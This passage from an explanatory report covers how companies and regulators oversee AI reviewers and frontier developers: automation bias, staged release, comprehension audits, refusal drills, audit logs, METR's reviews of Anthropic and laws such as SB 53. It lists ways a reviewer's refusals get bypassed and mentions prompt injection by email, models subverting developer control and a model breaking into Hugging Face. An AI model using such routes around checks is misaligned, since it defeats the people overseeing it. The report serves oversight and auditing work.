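Recording the human verdict is still useful because it keeps a record of any disagreement with the AI. If a risk officer writes "refuse", sees the AI's pass and changes to "pass", the software can send the launch to a second person. Over a year, the company can also count how often its officers change their minds and how often they were right the first time. The AI must also give its verdict before seeing the human's. Everett and colleagues found signs that their AI was influenced by the clinician's answer when it came first, even though the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently.

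Another option is to show people how doubtful the AI's answer is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. However, models often make the same mistakes, so the light may be green when all the models are wrong.

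### Random full reviews by people

A company can't have people review every launch from scratch, but it can have them fully review a random sample of approved launches without the AI's report. Reviewing 5 percent of the 458 approvals, or about 23 a year, would rarely catch a problem the AI missed.

Random reviews are more useful for keeping people in practice and for showing what they would notice that the AI doesn't. If people never do an unaided review, nobody can say whether they could take over when the AI reviewer fails or judge an appeal against its decision. The company should mix in old launches with known faults, so that reviewers have a realistic chance of finding something and the work doesn't become a formality. Nobody has established how much practice people need, but twenty-three reviews a year might be enough for two people and too few for twenty.

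### Staged release

A staged release limits the harm from a wrong approval and doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. If CrowdStrike had first sent its rules to 1 percent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even a few hundred computers would have been enough to reveal the fault, because machines crashed soon after receiving the rules.

Staging works less well for faults that are rare or slow to appear. Suppose one customer in 100,000 would try the trick with instructions hidden in an email. If the retailer first gives the refund assistant to 5,000 customers, there is about a 5 percent chance that any of them tries it, so a first week without incidents is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. Thieves may also wait until the assistant reaches everyone. The retailer should decide in advance which faults each stage could reveal, and look for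 the others by attacking the assistant. Staging is impossible once a model's weights are published for anyone to download.

### Comprehension audits

The most demanding remedy is to stop work that the people responsible for it can't explain. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for AI developers. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. They must explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and why they made the main decisions. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Each important part must be understood by at least one of them. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field understands.

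If the team fails, every release that depends on the work stops until the auditors have verified that the gap is closed. The hold stays in place if the team appeals or the meeting isn't scheduled. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything and can force it to withdraw earlier releases. The proposal bars retaliation against individuals and treats understanding as a shared duty of the team, partly to avoid scapegoating. No developer has tried the proposal yet, and its first trial would not include the power to block releases.

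Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace this understanding, mainly because nobody has shown that AI-run safety checks are adequate on their own. Until someone does, a company that relies on one AI to check another still has to establish whether the second AI's checks are adequate. The people in charge also need to understand the work to notice that an AI misread their request or that they asked for the wrong thing. Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless".

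The supporting data come from open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. The data don't measure understanding directly. Fewer comments suggest less attention, but they could also mean that AI tools now remove small errors before a person sees the code.

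The usual reply is that people cannot keep up. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, and 56 percent said keeping pace with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22 percent said it had become easier. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) argued that a team producing more changes than its reviewers can think about must add an automated first pass or accept that human review "becomes performative". Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, goes further and instructs its agents that people must not review code at all.

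AI review hasn't ended the shortage, though. In the same survey, most users of AI review thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users. This doesn't show that AI review makes the problem worse, since overloaded developers may be more likely to use it. Newman and colleagues recommend moving work back to authors, for example by requiring them to get an AI review before asking a colleague for one.

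The volume of code is a convincing argument against human review of every change, and people may be worse than AI at that job, as Anthropic's testers were with the planted dangerous commands. It is a much weaker argument against comprehension audits, because auditors can examine 17 pieces of work a quarter however much code the company produces. But the teams would still have to understand everything they might be asked about, so frequent audits would limit output to roughly what people can follow, and the disagreement is over whether that limit is worth accepting.

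Developers should probably have to explain their safeguards before releases that could do severe harm. A developer that can't explain how its new model's safeguards work can't tell whether the AI reviewer tested the right thing, and won't know where to look when something goes wrong. Requiring an explanation for a spelling correction in a reply template would waste time. The refund assistant needs a short audit. Before launch, someone from the risk office could ask the support team what happens when a customer's email contains an instruction. If nobody on the team knows, the launch should wait, even if the AI reviewer has passed it.

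## Testing whether the authority is real

A company can write good rules for refusals and overrides without knowing whether anyone follows them. An auditor can check by staging a refusal and by tracing what happened after real ones.

### A refusal drill

A drill tests whether a refusal holds, whereas seeded faults test whether the reviewer notices a problem. The fault in a drill should therefore be so blatant that the reviewer is sure to refuse it. For the retailer, this could be a version of the refund assistant that pays any card named in an email. The auditor could proceed as follows:

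1. Get approval from someone senior to both the release team and the risk office, such as the chair of the audit committee. Staff should know that the company runs drills, but not when.
2. Make the release harmless. Its payments should reach only a test account, and a switch outside the gate should keep it away from customers even if the gate fails.
3. Submit it through an ordinary team's account, with a launch date and a believable business case.
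4. After the refusal, try to launch it anyway, using only the permissions that the team and its AI agents normally have. Install it directly, rename it as a pilot, wait for a time limit to expire, or have an agent approve it from an employee's account.
5. Record who learned of the refusal, how soon, and whether they received the reviewer's own words. Note every attempt to lift the block, including phone calls.
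6. End the drill within a day or two, delete the release and any credential it obtained, and send the results straight to the board.

Staff may ask for an override through the procedure, as a team lead does by sending evidence to the risk office. A director who phones the engineer in charge of the reviewer's instructions is bypassing that procedure.

The auditor usually needs to try each technical route only once, because if direct installation works once it will probably work again. Managers are less predictable, so the auditor has to repeat the drills that test them. If they give in to pressure one time in five, a single drill has only a 20 percent chance of catching it, and the auditor would need 14 drills for a 95 percent chance.

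It is also hard to recreate the pressure with an invented product, because nobody's bonus depends on its launch. The company could instead have the reviewer refuse a real, important launch that is sound. That would show who calls whom in response, but it would delay the launch and teach staff that a refusal may be fake. Records of real refusals are usually better evidence of how managers behave.

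### Reading the log

The auditor should work from the deployment software's list of releases, not the reviewer's. Most patterns in the log have both a worrying and an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases without a verdict | Teams can bypass the gate | Recorded emergencies | Match each one to an emergency pass |
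| Few or no refusals | The reviewer is weak | Teams are careful | Submit seeded faults |
| Many overrides | Refusals are only advice | The reviewer is often wrong | Have an outsider judge the findings afresh |
| Very quick overrides | Signers don't read the report | The team had its evidence ready | Check which files the signers opened |
| Resubmissions until a pass | The team is searching for wording that passes | The team is repairing a difficult fault | Compare the code in each version |
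| Changes to the reviewer after refusals | Someone is removing an obstacle | The refusal exposed a real error | Run both versions on old cases |

A reviewer that never refuses anything deserves extra scrutiny. At the company with 500 deployments a year, the reviewer normally refuses 42, or 8.4 percent. If neither the reviewer nor the deployments had changed, the chance of it approving 42 deployments in a row would be about 2.5 percent. Careful work by the teams can't fully explain a long run of approvals, because this reviewer also refuses 5 percent of safe deployments. Teams that submitted only safe deployments would still get about 25 refusals a year, unless they had learned what triggers a false block.

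### A hard block that was only advice

Suppose the retailer gives its reviewer a hard block on new features, which only the head of the risk office and a second signer can override together. In one quarter the reviewer refuses 8 features. The risk office tells the board that managers overrode 3 of the refusals and the other 5 held. The auditor then traces all eight:

| Feature | What happened after the refusal | Finding fixed or disproved before launch? |
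|---|---|---|
| Higher refund limit | Override after 11 minutes | No |
| Transfer of loyalty points | Override after 6 minutes | No |
| Export of chat records | Override after 9 minutes | No |
| Delivery changes | Passed on the fourth submission with the same code | No |
| Gift-card refunds | Passed on the fifth submission with the same code | No |
| Address changes by email | Passed after a change to the reviewer's instructions | No |
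| Voice ordering | Launched as a "pilot" without a new verdict | No |
| Summaries of product reviews | Passed after the team fixed the fault in an hour | Yes |

Seven of the eight features went live although nobody had fixed or disproved the reviewer's finding. The eighth team did fix the problem, but the repair was so easy that a comment would probably have been enough to prompt it. The reviewer formally had a hard block, but the results look like those of an advisory review.

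Each refusal came with a report that takes about 20 minutes to read, but the second signer hadn't opened any of the three reports for the overridden features. The gate computed its hash from the whole launch pack, so a new description made the same code count as a new release. Pilots didn't need a credential.

The change to the instructions came a day after the refusal it reversed. With 8 refusals in about 65 working days, an unrelated change would fall on the day after a refusal roughly one time in eight, so the timing alone proves little. The auditor therefore runs the old and new instructions on all eight features. Only the verdict on the address-change feature differs, which suggests that someone wrote the new instruction to get that feature approved.

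The auditor also has to check whether the refusals were right. An independent engineer examines the seven findings and confirms four. Three wrong refusals out of seven is a respectable record for a reviewer, but when the features went live, nobody knew which three were wrong.

A drill might have found the pilot route and missed everything else, because no manager would have pushed to release an invented feature. From now on, the board should ask what share of refused releases went live with a finding still unanswered. That share was 88 percent here, while the reported override rate was 38 percent.

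### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The retailer's auditor can read every log, but outsiders checking a frontier AI developer usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. Some of the most detailed outside reviews come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

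METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had also argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm. METR put less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Limited capabilities will provide less reassurance as models become stronger.

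The public version of the report left out examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Claude Mythos 5 had made a similar criticism in its August review.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic that year followed the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. For example, the report counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

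The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version, but the private version described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

A finding of "probably safe, but the evidence is inadequate" would amount to a refusal only if Anthropic had to prove safety. METR could not block anything, so nobody had to decide whether it was a refusal.

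### Evaluators inside the companies

METR now has better access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto what they publish.

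A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors of its own: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
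| Publication and delay | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

OpenAI's terms vary between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. But Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is serious because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

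Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

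METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this work looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Such access matters for testing a reviewer's authority because attempts to get around a refusal are more likely to appear in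 messages between colleagues than in safety documents.

Even with better access, reviewers may not be able to show the public their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know they are taking much of the assessment on trust.

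Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR is small, has social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the strongest, since a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has some influence because Anthropic would attract a lot of criticism if it expelled the evaluators, but criticism that comes after a release can't stop it.

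At OpenAI, an assessor's warning can at least reach a body with the power to stop a launch. Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. The campaign notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee made these requests. They are better evidence of real authority than the committee's written powers, but they don't show what would happen if OpenAI's executives resisted.

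### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice both require developers to manage catastrophic risks. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarise the main duties:

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Signatories must let staff challenge risk decisions, and must keep risk staff independent and well resourced |
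| Independent assurance | The framework must describe how the developer works with third parties | Qualified outside evaluators must test new models, except those similar to or safer than an already assessed model |
| Whistleblowing | An anonymous internal channel and protection from retaliation | No retaliation for reporting systemic risks to the authorities, and a yearly reminder of the policy |

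Neither makes a human or AI reviewer's refusal binding. Under the Code, signatories are not to proceed if they judge a model's systemic risks unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

SB 53 could still give a refusal some legal force, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If the framework required two signatures to override the AI reviewer, overriding it without them would be a violation. But $1 million is little compared with the value of a frontier model, and a developer can avoid the fine by leaving the rule out. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

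The whistleblowing rules also leave a gap. SB 53 protects risk staff who report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so this protection may not cover an employee who tells them that a manager has bypassed a refusal.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. The report describes this as a first step and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation. For an auditor, the most useful addition would be a requirement that companies disclose how many releases went ahead after reviewers refused to approve them.

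### Amodei's proposal for a government block

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would let the US government block risky training. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

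Authority over training would address dangers that a check before release misses, since a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. It would also bind a developer whose executives wanted to go ahead, which no internal reviewer can do.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That could happen if only large developers can afford the assessments, although a threshold based on computing power or revenue would exempt most small companies.

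Other critics, responding to an earlier draft bill that leaked in October, doubt that Anthropic would accept a block the government could actually use. Calvin argued that the draft set an enormously high bar for the government to block development or deployment, and that it would override much of state law. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the draft was better than no bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. The November proposal deserves the same scrutiny, because a power that requires near-certain proof of danger would put the government in the position of Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

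Blocking training also requires a harder judgement than blocking a release, because officials would have to decide before there was a finished model to test. They would sometimes block safe runs and allow dangerous ones, and with so few large training runs it would take years to measure how often. They would also need to know that a run was under way and that it had stopped when ordered. In his September essay, Amodei described evaluators inside the laboratories as "the key step for verifiability", and a government block would depend heavily on what those evaluators were allowed to see and report.
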